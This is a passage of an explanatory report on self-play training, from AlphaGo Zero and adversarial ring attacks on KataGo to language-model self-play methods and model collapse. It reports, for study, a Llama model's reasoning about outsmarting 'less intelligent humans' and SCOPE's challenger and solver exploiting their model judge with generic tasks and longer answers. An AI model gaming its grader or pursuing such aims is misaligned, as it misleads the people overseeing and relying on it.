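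The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, because it looks ahead at what might follow. Learning to imitate the search therefore makes the network a little stronger, which makes the next search stronger too. The network's estimates of who will win stay tied to the rules of Go because they are trained on the actual results of the games.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and came up with new moves, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the score does not prove that human games had held the older program back. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught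 one was beating it within a day. In 2018 the team published AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to beat leading programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero produced its own examples and labels, but people supplied the task and the feedback. They gave it the rules of Go, which provided a perfect simulator, so the program could compute exactly what the board would look like after any move its search tried. They also gave it a scoring rule that unambiguously determines the winner of every finished game.

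Unlike a game, spam filtering has no rules that limit what a scammer can write next, and the filter can't simulate what happens after an email is delivered to determine whether the recipient loses money.

Having a clear winner matters most at the start of training. Even a game of random moves has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. In most other tasks, random attempts rarely succeed. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce a valid proof or a correct set of accounts, so it would have few if any successes to learn from.

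### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether self-play makes a program hard to trick, as one might expect when every training game is against an opponent playing to win. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, with some hand-made additions that greatly reduce the computation needed.

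The team trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It could place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights, and KataGo never changed in response. Over many games against KataGo, the adversary learned only from its own moves, because its goal was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When its search looked ahead to KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

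A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary learned to make KataGo pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

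When the team trained an adversary against the patched program, it found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's network puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent, and it often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The attack worked against the unpatched program too, and longer searches made KataGo harder to beat without making it safe. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of trials before each move:

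| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The test at that setting had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from roughly 58 to 84 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be remarkable, because the adversary is a poor player that human amateurs beat easily. Training it still took a lot of computation, about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14 per cent of what KataGo had used.

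People can copy the strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. He beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people have since used the attack against several more. So an attacker can develop a strategy on a program that anyone can download and then use it against one that is closed.

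### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and it then won 47 per cent of its games against that version playing at 4,096 visits per move.

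Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case they trained a new adversary against the defended program:

| Defended program | Its search per move | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
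| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| New network design | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from an attack that did not involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones when it needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. The network had trained under that rule and had an input marking the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. The May version still lost most of its games to another adversary, which used a larger, longer ring.

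In the second defence, the team spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, it learned to lose only a few per cent of games to each adversary it had trained against. A final adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, using 26 per cent as much computation as the defended program. Another, trained without seeing the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent at 512 visits using less than 5 per cent as much computation, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the training had some value.

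The third defence tested Wu's idea that the weakness might come from convolutional networks, which most strong Go programs had used. These networks build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might learn to judge whether a group is safe by passing information between nearby points, a method that could fail for a large ring. The team therefore trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, to roughly top human strength. It lost to a ring attack in 78 per cent of games. At 512 visits it also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it before.

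All but one of these attacks are variations on the ring, and a human novice who has had the trick explained can defend against every version. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection might eventually work. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine rounds.

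### Why self-play leaves gaps

Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's win is the other's loss. In such a game, a minimax strategy is one that gets the best possible average result against the most damaging opponent. If σ is the player's strategy, τ the opponent's, and u the player's average result, a minimax strategy achieves

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\; u(\sigma, \tau)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can beat it on average, even one who knows the strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best opponent can win against it than against the minimax strategy. In Go, two perfect players would each win half their games if they took each colour equally often. An adversary wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points, out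 of a possible 50.

Some idealised forms of self-play converge on a minimax strategy. In one, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. But a program that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it would switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version would beat the previous one but be just as easy to exploit.

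Wang and colleagues found that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is a clear exception to some researchers' earlier argument that strong players of real games rarely form such circles, because a better player tends to beat everyone whom a worse player beats.

Practical self-play also covers very little of the game. At around 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contained about a billion positions, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible ones. The network has to generalise to the rest, but training pushes it to be accurate only on positions like those it meets in self-play. Two strong copies of the same program seldom build the adversary's rings, so mistakes about rings rarely lose games in self-play. This is distribution shift again, except that an opponent now chooses the new distribution by looking for positions where the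 network plays worst.

Positions missing from the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs trained on many rings and still misjudged slightly different ones. They seem to have learned the particular shapes without the general idea that a ring can be captured. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training only by self-play discourages exploration, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

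Other methods may do better against hostile opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the level of top human players in the video game StarCraft II, trained against a varied population of opponents. Methods that aim more directly at a minimax strategy have beaten professionals at poker and worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Both teams call these approaches promising, but neither tested them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

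### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, believe that the success of self-play can extend far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

They claim that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. But their main argument would apply even if human data were unlimited, because no collection of existing text contains a theorem that nobody has proved. They add that a system trained on expert opinion from a thousand years ago would have reasoned about physics in religious terms, and that people moved beyond such ideas by running experiments.

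Silver and Sutton also argue that when an expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover an approach that the expert underrates. They would instead reward a recipe assistant when the user reports that the cake tasted good. A health assistant might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust the combination if the user is dissatisfied. People would still provide some data, but a small amount might guide a great deal of learning.

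AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more while working with a program that checks every step. AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than the one Silver and Sutton draw. In mathematics and board games, a program can check the result exactly, and AlphaProof did not start from nothing. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this kind never moved from simulations with precise rewards to the real world. They expect this to change soon because AI agents can now operate computers and measure many outcomes directly, but they report no experiment in which a system learned a broad range of real-world skills this way.

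Measured outcomes can also be poor substitutes for what people want. A health assistant rewarded for steps might encourage someone to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton reply that the user's reactions would correct such rewards over time, though they accept that a perfect result isn't guaranteed. This depends on people noticing the problem, and a slow change in blood pressure is harder to notice than an injured ankle.

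Human data also doesn't necessarily limit what a system can learn just because it leaves things out. AlphaProof went beyond the proofs it started with, and starting with them probably helped it avoid a long period of failure. The essay's argument is strongest against systems that only imitate people, and much weaker against a language model that learns first from human text and then from its own checked attempts. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at OpenAI and Anthropic still expect language models to make much more progress.

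Real experience is also slow to collect. AlphaGo Zero could finish 19 games a second, but a drug trial takes years, and Silver and Sutton themselves expect such delays to limit how fast AI can improve itself. KataGo had exact rules, a perfect simulator and enormous amounts of experience, yet it still had a weakness that amateurs could learn to exploit. A system that learns in the open world will have seen a far smaller share of the situations it could face than KataGo had in Go.

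### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue these ideas. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Sequoia, one of its investors, describes the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. The system is meant to learn without pre-training or imitation, in "a world built to teach it". Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has also invested, describes agents that learn continuously and discover new knowledge for themselves.

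This is stricter than AlphaProof's approach, since it rules out even a starting set of human proofs. But if people build the world and choose its rewards, they will still supply the tasks and the feedback, as they did for Go. The company would then have to build a world rich enough to teach general skills, with enough early successes for a beginner to learn from.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that three of the new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate part of its research. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which reflects investors' confidence but doesn't show whether the method works. As of September 2026, it did not appear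 to have published any results.

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton founded the Toronto lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Their plan builds on Oak, a design Sutton outlines in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of an Oak system keeps learning. The spam filter described earlier used the same step size for every weight, but Oak learns a separate one for each, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely change when a new example arrives. This is meant to keep the system from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones.

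Oak would also form its own concepts and plan with them. A household robot might learn to recognise a full kettle, set itself the task of filling one, and learn a skill for doing so. It would then learn to predict what happens when it uses that skill, and include the skill in a longer plan, such as making tea.

The two companies seem to differ on simulated worlds and on human data. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview, Sutton and Javed argue that any simulator people write is tiny and inaccurate compared with the real world, so an agent should learn its own model of the world and keep correcting it. Javed accepts pretraining on human data, but he objects that developers stop a model's learning once people start using it.

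MuZero, a 2020 DeepMind system that Sutton and Silver cite in their essay, learned models of Go, chess and Atari video games and planned with them. Sutton therefore goes too far when he says in the interview that nobody has yet built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed's version, that no system has done this with concepts it discovered for itself, is more defensible.

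Oak Lab does not appear to have published results either. Sutton points to continual backpropagation, a method he and colleagues published in *Nature* before the company existed. It regularly adds units with random weights so that the network stays able to learn. He hopes to combine it with learned step sizes to produce much better continual learning in "the next couple years". The company's longer-term goal is a trillion-weight system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current hardware.

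## Can a language model set its own training tasks?

A language model can write its own coding problems and learn from the results, because a computer can run a short program to find out what it does. This feedback is similar to that in Go, where the rules determine who won. Some teams have replaced the code check with votes, documents or a copy of the model to extend the method to subjects where no program can check the answer.

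### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a team based mainly at Tsinghua University trained one language model in two roles. The proposer writes tasks and the solver attempts them. Every task involves a Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one:

- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input 5, and has to predict the output, 11.
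- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 11, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In an induction task, it sees a description and a few pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 5, and has to write the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system discards a task if its program crashes, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and adds new inputs and a description. The solver sees only half of the resulting input-output pairs, and the program it writes has to work on the other half, so it can't succeed by listing the answers it has seen.

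Valid tasks go into a collection. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes a few old ones and an instruction to produce something different. The team started the collection with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and says the model could have started without it.

The proposer's reward depends on the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, r̄:

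$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task. If two succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75. If six succeed, the proposer gets 0.25. It gets the highest reward, 0.875, when only one attempt succeeds, so the formula favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do. Without the zero for complete failure, the proposer could get the most reward by setting impossible tasks. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer and solver share the same weights, so each training step updates both.

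The team tested the results on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. The overall score is the mean of the two averages:

| Starting model | Curated questions used in training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no further training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none (Absolute Zero) | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 in mathematics | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
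| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | no further training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none (Absolute Zero) | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 in coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The team emphasises that its best model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best model trained on curated questions, but the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5. Among models built on the general version, the one trained on 57,000 curated questions beat Absolute Zero by 1.8 points. Among those built on the coding version, Absolute Zero won by about six points. Most of that lead came from mathematics, although neither model had practised any mathematics in this stage of training.

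Learning to set better tasks accounted for only a small part of the gain. When the team started from the general version and trained the solver but not the proposer, the overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. Training on deduction tasks alone gave 43.3. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on varied tasks with reliable checks.

The results depend heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B, which was much weaker at these tests, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on curated mathematics questions took it to 20.5. The Llama model also once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team calls this an "uh-oh moment" and concludes that such systems still need human oversight. One strange passage is weak evidence of how a model would behave, but people have fewer chances to notice such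 text when a model writes its own tasks.

### Tasks that no program can check

Absolute Zero only works for tasks whose answers Python can compute. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the code check. Its solver answers each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. The proposer, called the challenger, gets the most reward when about half of the solver's answers match the pseudo-label, and loses reward for repetitive questions. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on general reasoning tests had risen by 3.81 points.

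The most common answer can still be wrong. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, the pseudo-label is 12. If the right answer is 15, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding et al., 2026) reduces this risk by keeping a question only if the most common answer is well ahead of the runner-up. That removes questions that split the model's answers, but not those on which it makes the same mistake nearly every time.

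*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from documents instead. One model again has two roles. As the challenger, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the text. As the reasoner, it has to answer without seeing the passage, and a program compares its answer with the challenger's. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play without documents stalls partly because the proposer and solver know the same things, so the proposer soon runs out of questions that are both new and answerable.

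Their challenger gets the full reward of 1 when the reasoner answers correctly in four of eight attempts. The reward falls to about 0.82 for two or six correct attempts, and to 0.37 for one. Absolute Zero would give its highest reward for that single success. The more cautious reward is probably sensible here, because the challenger may have misread the document, and its answer is more likely to be wrong if the reasoner almost never matches it.

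To check that both roles improved, Liu and colleagues tested later versions of each against an early version of the other. The early reasoner's success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent as the challenger learned to write harder questions. The reasoner's success rate on the early challenger's questions rose from 55 to 85 per cent.

Wei and colleagues compared the three methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, using their own runs for R-Zero and another team's published figures for the other two:

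| Starting model | Before self-play | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.8 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 24.7 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 38.4 |

Documents helped in two of the three cases and made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B-Base. That model scored 57.4 without documents when trained with Wei and colleagues' method. The method compares failed attempts with ones that match the majority answer, records the kind of mistake, and generates new questions that target it. But a separate instruction-tuned model diagnoses the mistakes, so the method replaces documents with help from another model.

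All these methods need short answers that a program can compare. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to open-ended work, such as research reports, plans and creative writing. A challenger writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, and a solver searches for information and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as judge. It reads the article, lists the criteria a good answer should meet, and scores the solver's answer by the share of criteria it meets.

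The team had to stop both roles from exploiting the judge. Without a check that tasks fitted their source articles, the challenger wrote generic ones. Without a penalty for length, the solver's answers kept growing, because the judge tended to prefer longer ones. With these safeguards, three rounds of self-play gave the following averages on eight open-ended benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on about 9,000 curated prompts | SCOPE |
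|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

The largest gain was 10.4 points. SCOPE beat the curated prompts on two models and came within half a point on the third. The biggest contrast was in creative writing, where training Qwen3-8B on curated prompts lowered its score from 24.9 to 21.0, while SCOPE raised it to 28.4. A single language model from OpenAI graded the benchmarks, so these scores don't measure how human readers would judge the writing.

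Kwan and colleagues call the method "data-free", which is true only in a narrow sense. It uses no curated prompts, but it uses Wikipedia, and the starting models had already learned from instructions and preferences that other developers chose. The judge's standards come from that training.

In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a code checker gives reliable feedback on a narrow range of tasks, while letting a model write tasks freely covers more subjects but allows errors into training. Their compromise is a library of "skills", each with instructions, examples and a program that checks tasks of one kind. The system adds and revises skills as it learns. They tested it only on software tool use and logic puzzles, both of which a program can check.

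### Starting from random weights

All the systems described so far started with a model already trained on a large amount of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to train without any human text. They started with two small networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short computer programs that each produce a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) when run. The other, the learner, trains to predict each next byte, much as a language model predicts the next token.

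The programs use a tiny language with eight basic instructions, plus ten shortcuts that the team added. The language can in principle express any computation. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even an untrained generator produces usable programs.

Choosing the generator's reward was harder. If it earned more for sequences that are hard to predict, it could simply output random bytes, from which the learner can learn nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that push the learner's weights along the line in which they have been moving:

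$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e) \right\rangle\right|$$

Here y is the program's output, L is the learner's loss, and θ_e is the learner's weights at round e. The term in brackets is the change in those weights since round e/2, so at round 1,000 it is the change since round 500. P_e adjusts for the size of the training steps. A sequence that the learner already predicts well scores low because its gradient is near zero. Random bytes can have a large gradient, but they should also score low because that gradient should rarely line up with the change in the learner's weights.

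The team then tested the learner on real data without any further training. The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the learner's predictions. A predictor that gives all 256 values equal probability needs 8. These are the results for learners with about a million weights, with four of them averaged in each case:

| Real data | Learner trained on random programs | Learner trained by self-play |
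|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes (control) | 8.02 | 8.02 |

So self-play taught the learner something that applies to real data, and choosing the programs well made a large difference. The team searched 164 million random programs and found none that produced a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The generator found one by round 512, after proposing roughly half a million programs.

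The learner could also pick up a rule from examples in its input. Given enough examples, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list with almost 100 per cent accuracy.

However, the learner predicts English very poorly, at 5.34 bits per byte, where lower is better. Predicting from the frequency of each character in English text gives about 4.5. Larger learners did better, but none had more than 25 million weights. A simpler method, training learners on sequences from randomly generated grammars, beat self-play on text and code but did worse on images, speech and music.

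Cowsik and colleagues fitted a curve to the improvement from extra computation:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that more computation can't lower, and b determines how fast the loss falls towards it. For web text b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25 per cent of the loss above the floor. Published studies of training on real text imply about 10 to 20 per cent. This faster fall doesn't make self-play a better way to learn English, because the floor should be higher when the learner never sees any English.

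Self-play may be more practical as preparation for ordinary training. A network with 24.4 million weights that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to reach its final level, while one that started from random weights needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play.

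People and real data still influenced the experiment. The team designed the language and the reward, and used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not to update the weights. The team also says self-play cannot teach facts about the world. A learner may discover that patterns repeat or that opening brackets need closing ones, but not the capital of France or the wording of recent scams. In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, calls it "a proof of concept involving small models".

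### What each method still takes from outside

"Zero data" and "data-free" mean different things in these projects:

| Method | Human data in the starting model | Further examples | What people decide about the tasks | Source of labels or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | web text and code | one trivial program, which is optional | three kinds of Python task | Python |
| R-Zero | web text and code | none | prompts and rules for question-writing | majority vote of the solver's own answers |
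| SPICE | web text and code | 20,000 documents | multiple-choice or short-answer questions | answers from the documents, compared by a program |
| SCOPE | web text, code, instructions and preferences | Wikipedia articles | four kinds of open-ended task | a frozen copy of the starting model |
| Generator and learner with random weights | none | none for training; web text and DNA for choosing settings | a programming language with ten added shortcuts | the actual next byte |

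People also designed every reward formula. R-Zero uses the least outside input during self-play, but its labels are the least reliable as a result. Only the last system starts from a model that wasn't trained on human text, and it has almost no information about the world.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Since most of these systems start from a pretrained model, their gains may come from using existing abilities more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, argued in 2025 that this is mostly what happens when developers train language models on checkable problems. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training and gave each many attempts per problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance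 of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 20 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. Further training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers its rate on the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the further-trained model solves only the first.

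Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did let it solve new problems, which suggests that the other models were limited because they learned only from their own attempts.

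Another 2025 study supports this conclusion. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model could already do. They mostly failed to improve Llama models. This is a reason for caution about Absolute Zero's large mathematics gains, which also came from Qwen2.5 models and were much smaller on Llama.

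One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. They checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and on two sets of competition problems the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at up to 1,024 attempts. Their result depends on how accurately the checking model judges reasoning.

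Others have reported that training produced abilities the starting model seemed to lack. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt, but they found no such new abilities on some mathematics tests. In a more controlled experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

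Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue offered a way to reconcile these findings in December 2025. They used artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve more problems within 128 attempts only when the problems were slightly beyond its existing ability. It added little on problems the model had already mastered, and could not make up for missing basic knowledge.

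That is the difficulty the proposers aim for, so self-play could in principle add abilities step by step, though it can't easily take large steps. If the solver has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task, all eight attempts will fail 92 per cent of the time, and Absolute Zero's proposer will then get no reward for setting it. The main scores for Absolute Zero, SPICE and SCOPE measure how well a model does in a single attempt, so they don't show how far this process goes. A better test would take problems that the starting model had failed hundreds of times and give the trained model the same number of attempts.

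The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so it could in theory produce almost any proof by chance. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the model could already produce the solution before training, but users would almost never have seen it.

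## What goes wrong when a system learns from its own output?

Most self-play results for language models come from only a few rounds of training, during which scores usually rise. Over more rounds, the model's output can lose variety, its mistakes can become training labels, and it can learn to produce bad answers that its grader scores highly. New training can also damage what the model has already learned, or even its ability to learn.

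### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. Early on, the models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output has very little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that each generation learns from a limited sample, though imperfect networks and training methods also contribute.

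Suppose gift-card scams make up 0.1 per cent of all emails, and a generator that reproduces every kind of email at its true frequency writes 1,000 emails for the next generator to learn from. The chance that none of them is a gift-card scam is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next generator gives these scams a probability of zero, and no later generator in the chain produces them.

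The simplest case to calculate is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose variance measures how widely its values spread. Draw 100 values from one and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

This is slightly too small on average, because the values lie closer to their own mean x̄ than to the true one. Its expected value is 99 per cent of the true variance. If each round draws 100 new values from the latest curve and fits again, the expected variance after t rounds is

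$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = 0.99^{\,t}\,\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the original variance is left on average. In the median run, only about 13 per cent is left. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 values per round, the expected variance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 37 per cent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But the median variance still falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 rounds, because a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent of the original. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance converges to zero with probability 1.

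They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on real Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had it continue every passage in the training set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. When the later models trained without any of the original text, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

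When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact. The team generated text with a search that favours likely continuations, which probably made rare ones disappear faster.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can keep their old data and add to it. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulates. The bell curve behaves the same way. If every fit uses the original 100 values and all those generated since, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent at the first fit, 0.25 per cent at the second and 0.11 per cent at the third. The share left after t fits is

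$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100k^2}\right) > 0.983$$

so the total loss never reaches 1.7 per cent, however many rounds follow.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this collapse as inevitable, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that analyses the bell-curve case, argues that even 1 per cent of real data makes a qualitative difference.

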